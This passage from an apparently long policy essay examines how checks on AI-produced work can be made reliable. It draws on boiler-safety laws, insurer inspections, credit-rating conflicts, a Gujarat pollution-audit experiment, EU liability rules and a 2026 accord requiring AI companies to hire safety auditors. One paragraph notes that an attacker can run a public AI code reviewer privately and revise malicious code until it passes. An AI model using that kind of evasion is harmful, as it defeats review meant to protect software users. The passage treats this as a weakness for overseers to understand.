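This evidence supports Catalini and colleagues' assumption that AI reviewers share faults with the systems they review, but it does not show how often reviewers would miss the same faults in an adopter's code. Answering multiple-choice questions is different from finding faults in code, and the 60 per cent figure covers only questions that both models got wrong. The models in both studies are also old now. An adopter could get a better figure by planting known faults in its own code and counting how many each of two reviewers misses and how many both miss.

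An organisation can also make its reviewers less alike. Hiding the author's reasoning, as Sumner did, stops that reasoning from misleading a reviewer, but it doesn't supply knowledge that the model lacks. Using a model from another company may help a little. Using a different method probably helps more, because compilers, tests and proof checkers don't depend on the model's training text. Bun's team used AI reviewers, the Rust compiler, the old tests and random inputs, and each caught faults that others had missed.

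An AI reviewer that starts afresh on each change probably has an advantage over people, because earlier clean results can't make it less likely to report a problem. The volunteers who searched for rare targets became less willing to report one as targets grew scarcer. However, a widely available AI reviewer is weak against sabotage, because an attacker can run it privately and keep revising the malicious code until it passes.

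### Which tasks come within reach

| Task | What a machine can check against | What still needs a person |
|---|---|---|
| Translating an existing program | The old program and its tests | Behaviour that nobody tested |
| Compressing files or calculating tax | An exact specification | Whether the specification is right |
| Changing one feature of a business program | Tests of everything that should stay the same | Whether the new feature is what users need |
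| Designing a new product | Very little until people use it | Most of the judgement |
| Setting a company's strategy | Nothing until results arrive, perhaps years later | Nearly all of it |

Catalini and colleagues' pessimism fits the last two rows well. A strategy whose faults take ten years to show is hard to verify however fast computers become, and nobody knows how often a second AI's opinion of it would be wrong. In the first two rows, machines have already taken over much of the checking that the model reserves for experts.

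A check's speed may matter more than its price. In the two-firm game, even a free check helped little if it was slow. Automated tests and proof checkers usually finish within minutes or hours, which leaves a rival little time to get ahead.

This only works once there are tests or a specification to check against, though. Bun's programmers had built up their tests over about five years before anyone thought of using them to check a translation by AI. A firm with a new product would have to write the tests or the specification from scratch, and a rival could launch in the meantime.

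## Making unchecked use costly: liability, insurance and independent audits

A firm saves money by skipping a check only if the faults the check would have caught cost it little. Governments, courts and insurers can raise that cost. They did this with steam boilers over several decades and, judging by the records, some measures worked much better than others.

### Explosions on the rivers

A steam boiler is under pressure and can burst if its metal is weak or gets too hot. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) cites an estimate that boiler explosions on American steamboats killed 3,270 people between 1816 and 1848. Passengers could not judge whether a boiler was safe before they boarded. Owners who neglected their boilers risked losing a boat, while putting the lives of passengers and crew at risk.

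Some remedies for boiler explosions were available early. Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion* describes a city panel that recommended testing boilers and fitting two safety valves, one of them locked to prevent tampering. The state legislature ignored the proposal. In 1830 an explosion on the steamboat *Helen McGregor* killed about 60 people near Memphis, and the federal government paid the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia to study the causes. Its researchers blew up test boilers in a quarry and disproved a popular theory that overheated water turned into explosive gas. But the Institute printed only 500 separate copies of the report, and few people on the rivers knew of it.

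Congress passed its first safety law in 1838, after the *Moselle* exploded near Cincinnati and killed 151 people. Federal judges appointed inspectors, who had to examine each boiler twice a year. To prevent one conflict of interest, the law barred anyone with a stake in making engines or boilers from serving as an inspector. But the boat's owner paid the inspector $5 per inspection, which was the inspector's only income from the job, and the law gave no criteria for passing or failing a boiler. Langlois and colleagues describe many of the inspections as perfunctory or fraudulent. Even an honest inspector could learn very little about a boiler's strength just by looking at it.

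The 1838 law also relied on liability, making an explosion evidence of the owner's negligence unless the owner could show otherwise. But few victims sued, partly because many owners had too little money to pay damages.

A second law, in 1852, corrected several of these faults. The government now paid the inspectors, and Mystic Seaport's *Steamboat Regulatory Documents* records that the president appointed nine supervisors to oversee them. Inspectors had to test each boiler every year by filling it with water at one and a half times its working pressure, so that a weak boiler would fail without scalding anyone. The law also required a locked safety valve and let inspectors license engineers and pilots. A passenger boat that did not comply could not get its papers.

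Many owners on the western rivers wanted the inspections reformed, and owners also pressed for the licences. Langlois and colleagues suggest that licensing may have solved a prisoner's dilemma, in which each owner saved money by hiring unqualified engineers as long as rivals could do the same.

The table averages the yearly rates that Langlois and colleagues give for the western rivers. A person-mile is one passenger or crew member carried one mile.

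| Period | Explosions per billion person-miles | Deaths per billion person-miles |
|---|---|---|
| 1825–29 | 44 | 238 |
| 1834–38, before the first law | 23 | 250 |
| 1839–43, after the first law | 10 | 83 |
| 1848–52, before the second law | 8 | 105 |
| 1853–60, after the second law | 2 | 28 |

Langlois and colleagues found that the 1852 law greatly reduced explosions, but they found no significant effect of the 1838 law. Their analysis allowed for the fact that builders and crews had been making boilers safer all along. From 1853 to 1860, explosions were on average about 63 per cent less frequent than expected from the earlier trend. A simple before-and-after comparison gives both laws too much credit, because explosions became about half as frequent after the first law, when inspections were close to useless, and about 70 per cent less frequent after the second.

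Even that estimate may be too high. Better water gauges and a pump that kept boilers supplied with water while a boat was stopped came into wide use just before 1852. In 1849 the government printed 10,000 copies of a report summarising the Franklin Institute's findings. Langlois and colleagues think the Institute's research may have done more for safety than regulation did.

Accounts from the time also need some caution. According to *Steamboat Act of 1852*, seven explosions killed more than 700 people in the eight months before the law passed. Langlois and colleagues' rates imply only about 240 deaths on the western rivers in all of 1852, so the higher figure probably includes other waters or other kinds of accident. A supporter of the law claimed in Scientific American's *The New Steamboat Law* that no passenger had died on the Mississippi or its tributaries in the first seven months of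 1853. The rates imply about ten deaths that year, but these could have been crew members or people who died after July.

### Insurers that inspected what they insured

The steamboat laws did not cover boilers in factories. In 1866 a group of engineers and businessmen in Connecticut founded the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, which inspected and insured boilers. According to Munich Re's *The History of Hartford Steam Boiler*, the founders saw insurance as both an incentive to inspect and a guarantee that the inspection was good.

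Owners paid for Hartford's inspections, just as they had paid the steamboat inspectors of 1838. A steamboat inspector kept his $5 even if the boiler exploded the next day. But Hartford had a financial reason to inspect carefully, because it had to pay for the damage if a boiler it insured exploded.

In January 1871 Hartford's inspectors examined 1,030 boilers and found 431 defects, 163 of them dangerous, according to a Scientific American report reprinted in HackerNoon's *The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company* (2023). That is about one dangerous defect for every six boilers. If one dangerous defect in 100 would have led to an explosion costing $10,000, inspecting a boiler would have saved an average of about $16, so by the rule for when checking pays, a $10 inspection would have been worthwhile. The real figures are unknown because nobody left the defects unrepaired to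 measure how many would cause explosions or how much damage they would do.

Hartford also needed a definition of a good boiler. It drew up standards in 1888, and the American Boiler Manufacturers Association adopted them a year later, according to the National Board, an organisation of boiler inspectors. Turning standards into law took longer. State inspection bills failed repeatedly in the 1890s because legislators feared hardship for people who made or bought portable boilers for farms and oil wells, according to a trade article preserved by Maritime History of the Great Lakes. In the article's words, "those needing the inspection most opposed it most violently".

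The same article reports 157 boiler explosions in cities and towns between 1886 and 1896, against 1,985 in country districts. This could mean that inspections in cities worked, but the figures prove little unless we also know how many boilers each area had, how old they were and how hard people ran them.

In 1905 a boiler explosion at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killed 58 people. The state adopted boiler rules in 1908, according to Design World, and the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) produced a national code in 1914, which the National Board lists as published in 1915. ASME's *The True Harnessing of Steam* reports that some manufacturers opposed the limits on pressure and that several railway managers wanted different inspection requirements. The code was a private document and became compulsory only where a state adopted it.

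The first steamboat law came 22 years after the start of Hunter's count of steamboat deaths, and the first that worked came 14 years later, in 1852. On land, the ASME code came 48 years after Hartford was founded. The evidence that insurance and the code reduced explosions is weaker than the evidence for the 1852 law, because owners who bought insurance may have been more careful to begin with, and steel replaced iron over the same period. A better test would compare explosions per boiler in states that adopted the code early and states that adopted it late.

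### When the assessed party pays

The fifth premise is that people paid to check things for others have reasons to approve them. Credit rating agencies are a well-studied example. An agency grades a company's bonds by how likely the company is to repay them. Investors rely on the grades, but the company issuing the bonds pays for them, and it wants a high grade so that it can borrow at a lower rate.

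Reputation should discourage a rating agency from inflating its grades, since investors will ignore an agency whose grades prove worthless. Suppose an agency could gain 15 by inflating a rating, with a 20 per cent chance that investors would find out and the agency would lose all its future profits. If those profits are worth 100, the expected loss is 20, which exceeds the gain, so the agency does better to rate honestly. But if competition reduces them to 50, the expected loss falls to 10 and inflating the rating becomes more profitable.

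Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, tested whether competition has this effect. Moody's and Standard & Poor's had long dominated the American market, but a third agency, Fitch, went from issuing fewer than one in ten ratings in the typical industry in 1997 to about a third by 2007. Fitch grew more in some industries than in others, so Becker and Milbourn could compare them.

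Where Fitch had a larger share, the two older agencies gave higher ratings, and those ratings matched the market's pricing of the bonds less closely and predicted default less well. When Fitch's share was low, companies that Standard & Poor's rated as speculative were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as companies it rated as safer, compared with only 2.2 times when Fitch's share was high.

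Fitch does not seem to have grown mainly where defaults were hard to predict, since companies' accounts predicted default just as well in the industries where it grew. Its growth was also not related to profits or demand for credit. Becker and Milbourn got similar results when they used only the growth that Fitch's 1995 market share would have predicted. However, this is not an experiment, and the pattern may not hold for every kind of rating. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* appears to find less rating inflation under competition when agencies rate governments.

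Having more assessors, the obvious remedy, seems to have made the conflict of interest worse, at least for corporate bonds. A company that dislikes its assessor's standards can more easily threaten to leave if other assessors want the work.

### An experiment with pollution auditors

Another possible remedy is to change who picks and pays the assessor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested this with the pollution regulator of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

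Since 1996 Gujarat had required factories with high pollution potential to hire a private auditor, who visited three times a year, measured air and water pollution, and sent a report to the regulator. As safeguards, auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for false reports. Yet plants paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) on average for an audit, while a proper one cost about 40,000 at a typical textile plant, so some auditors are unlikely to have taken all the measurements.

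The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. A random draw put 233 under new rules, and the other 240 continued as before.

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, so a plant could no longer choose a lenient one.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to do the work properly.
3. Engineers from independent colleges returned without warning to repeat a random fifth of the auditor's readings. These were called back-checks.
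4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

An auditor could get away with one false reading four times out of five. But if an auditor invented ten readings, there was an 89 per cent chance that the engineers would repeat at least one.

Near the end of the second year, the researchers also had engineers back-check some of the plants still under the old rules, so they could compare reported and actual pollution in both groups. The first two rows below cover fine particles in smoke, and the third covers all the pollutants.

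| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' readings just below the legal limit (75 to 100 per cent of it) | 73% | 39% |
| Engineers' readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Readings that auditors falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particles, but the engineers found that 59 per cent did. The new rules reduced false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at once reported more truthfully where the new rules applied, so the improvement did not come from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

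About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups. Plants under the new rules polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary). Most of the fall was in water pollution, and the dirtiest plants made the largest cuts. The share of readings within the legal limits barely rose, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above those limits. The estimate partly reflects a few extremely dirty plants under the old rules. When Duflo and colleagues limited the influence of the highest 1 per cent of readings, the reduction was 0.11 standard deviations.

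The experiment tested the four changes together, so it cannot show how much each contributed. But reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests that the pay had its own effect. Duflo and colleagues thought the changes depended on one another. For example, back-checks would do less good if plants could still choose their auditors, because a lenient auditor would keep getting work.

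Plant owners also had reason to fear a truthful report, because the regulator had cut off water or electricity to about a tenth of the plants in the year before the experiment. Honest audits might have changed much less where nobody acted on them.

### Europe's new rules for software

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product. If a defective product injures someone, the maker has to pay compensation even if it was not careless, and it cannot use a contract to exclude that liability.

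Suppose a company uses a coding agent to update the software in its home batteries, and the update causes a family's battery to catch fire. The family can claim compensation from the company without having to show that anyone should have reviewed the code more carefully.

The directive also helps people who cannot examine how a product works. A court can order the company to disclose evidence, and can presume that the product was defective if the company refuses. The court can also presume a defect, or that the defect caused the harm, where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claim is likely to be right. Claimants normally have ten years from when the product went on sale to bring a claim, or 25 for injuries that are slow to appear.

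But only individuals can claim, and only for certain kinds of harm, such as injury, damage to private property or the loss of personal data. A firm that loses money because a coding agent corrupted its invoices has to rely on its contract with the supplier. A bank that uses an AI tool to refuse loans does not count as making a defective product under these rules. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to make other claims about AI easier, but withdrew it in 2025.

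Except in countries that have removed it, makers also have a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. If courts accept this defence readily for AI models that nobody can fully verify, companies will escape liability for the faults that are hardest to find.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act imposes duties on companies before any harm occurs. From December 2027, companies that sell software or connected devices in the EU must design them securely, take care over the components they use and provide security updates, usually for at least five years. Since September 2026 they have had to report a weakness within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting it. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

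Most companies can assess their own products under the act. Makers of some sensitive products, such as firewalls, need an outside assessor, whom they choose and pay. Juniper's firewalls also had certificates from an accredited laboratory, so how well outside assessment works will depend on whether regulators check the assessors.

### What insurers will cover

Insurers could do for AI what Hartford did for boilers, but some have tried to avoid the risk. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude claims involving AI from some policies. AIG said it had no plans at the time to use its exclusions. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. A firm whose policy doesn't mention AI may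 still be covered, but may not find out until it makes a claim.

Other insurers sell cover specifically for AI. Munich Re, which now owns Hartford Steam Boiler, has done so since 2018. In 2025 the start-up Armilla and underwriters at Lloyd's of London began offering a policy that pays if a company's AI tool performs much worse than it did at the outset. If a chatbot answered 95 per cent of questions correctly in the initial assessment and later only 85 per cent, the company might be able to claim for the resulting losses. The insurer has to measure the tool's performance before writing such a policy, so an insured tool has been at least partly verified.

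The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company combines insurance for AI agents with its own standard and audits. In a submission to the Financial Stability Board, which advises governments on financial risks, it recommended that a firm's own staff test an AI system, people outside the project challenge the results, internal auditors examine the controls, and outside assessors add their own checks where needed. The company would gain business from this advice, but an insurer that has to pay for failures also has a reason to want the checks done well.

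Insurers need to know how often losses occur, but there is little record of losses from AI. Suppose an insurer covers 300 firms for $10 million each and has no claims in the first year. By the 3/*n* rule, the yearly risk could still be as high as 1 per cent, with expected payouts of $100,000 per firm. If the true risk is one in 10,000, expected payouts are only $1,000 per firm. The insurer will attract few customers if it charges for the worst case, but may go bankrupt if it guesses too low. Past claims also become less informative as the tools change with each new version.

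The boilers Hartford insured exploded one at a time, so premiums from the sound ones could pay for the losses. Many firms now use the same few AI models, and one fault could cause losses at all of them on the same day. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times that insurers could absorb a loss of several hundred million dollars at one company, but not thousands of losses from one AI provider's mistake.

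### Auditors for six AI companies

On 29 September 2026, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed an accord on AI safety with President Trump. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) calls it voluntary but "morally binding". Deadlines followed in December, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. By 31 December, each company must form an internal team and "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety". By 31 January 2027, it must have minimum internal standards, and it will aim to have an independent committee of its board review its compliance.

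The experience with boilers, bonds and factories suggests asking who picks the auditor, who pays, and who checks the auditor's work.

| Scheme | Who picks the assessor | Who pays | Who checks the assessor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steamboats, 1838 law | Federal judges | The boat's owner | No effective check |
| Steamboats, 1852 law | The government | The government | Nine supervising inspectors |
| Corporate bond ratings | The company that issues the bonds | The same company | Investors, after defaults |
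| Gujarat, old rules | The plant | The plant | The regulator, mostly as a formality |
| Gujarat, new rules | A random draw | A central fund | Engineers who repeat a fifth of the readings |
| Six AI companies | Each company | Presumably each company | Nobody named in the published dates |

The accord most resembles the arrangements that worked badly. Its timing is also a problem, because the companies must hire auditors a month before their minimum standards are due. Each company sets its own standards, so an auditor could truthfully report that a company had met a low one. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

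The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that Trump plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, which could supervise the auditors if it had the staff and the power. AI companies could also pay for audits through a common fund, let an outside body assign the auditors, and have a second auditor repeat a random fifth of the tests. These measures wouldn't require the companies to agree on how fast to develop AI, so they should raise fewer legal problems than agreements between rivals to slow down.

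Gujarat's method would be harder to apply to AI, though. Two engineers who measure the same chimney in the same way should get similar results, but two honest auditors may disagree about whether a model is safe. Gujarat also had 42 audit firms in the first year, while few organisations can examine the most advanced AI models. An auditor may depend on the company it audits for access, and that company may control what the auditor can publish, as Anthropic did with METR.

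Internal auditors would get access more easily. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) proposes that they report directly to the board, independently of the managers whose work they examine, and that they complement outside evaluations. They would still depend on the company for their jobs, and their findings would usually stay inside it.

### Where these measures fail

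Liability does little when nobody can trace the harm. Users of a weak encryption library may never learn that it harmed them, and someone whose data leaks may be unable to tell which of 50 companies leaked it. Rules that let courts presume a defect help only people who know they have been harmed and can identify a likely cause.

Liability also does little when the harm exceeds what the company owns, as with the steamboat owners. Suppose a company worth $10 million has a one in 1,000 chance each year of causing $10 billion of harm. The expected harm is $10 million a year, but the company can lose only what it has, so its own expected loss is $10,000. It would not spend $100,000 on a check that removed the risk entirely. Compulsory insurance would help up to the limit of the policy, but few insurers would cover $10 billion.

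Audits can become a formality. In Gujarat, auditors filed reports that looked like evidence, but the regulator hardly read them because it knew they were unreliable. FedRAMP had a related problem when Microsoft paid the firms that assessed its cloud service. Repeating a random sample of an audit would expose invented results and cost much less than repeating all of it, but it would not reveal that the auditors had tested for the wrong thing.

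The cost of compliance can also protect large firms from smaller rivals. A $500,000 audit takes 5 per cent of the revenue of a company with sales of $10 million, but only 0.005 per cent if sales are $10 billion. Legislators who worried about the makers of portable boilers had a reasonable concern, although a small boiler could still kill people nearby. Rules can ease the burden by requiring the most expensive checks only where a fault could do great harm, whatever the size of the firm. A start-up whose software takes meeting minutes would then need few checks, while one whose software controls a power station would need as many as its largest competitor.
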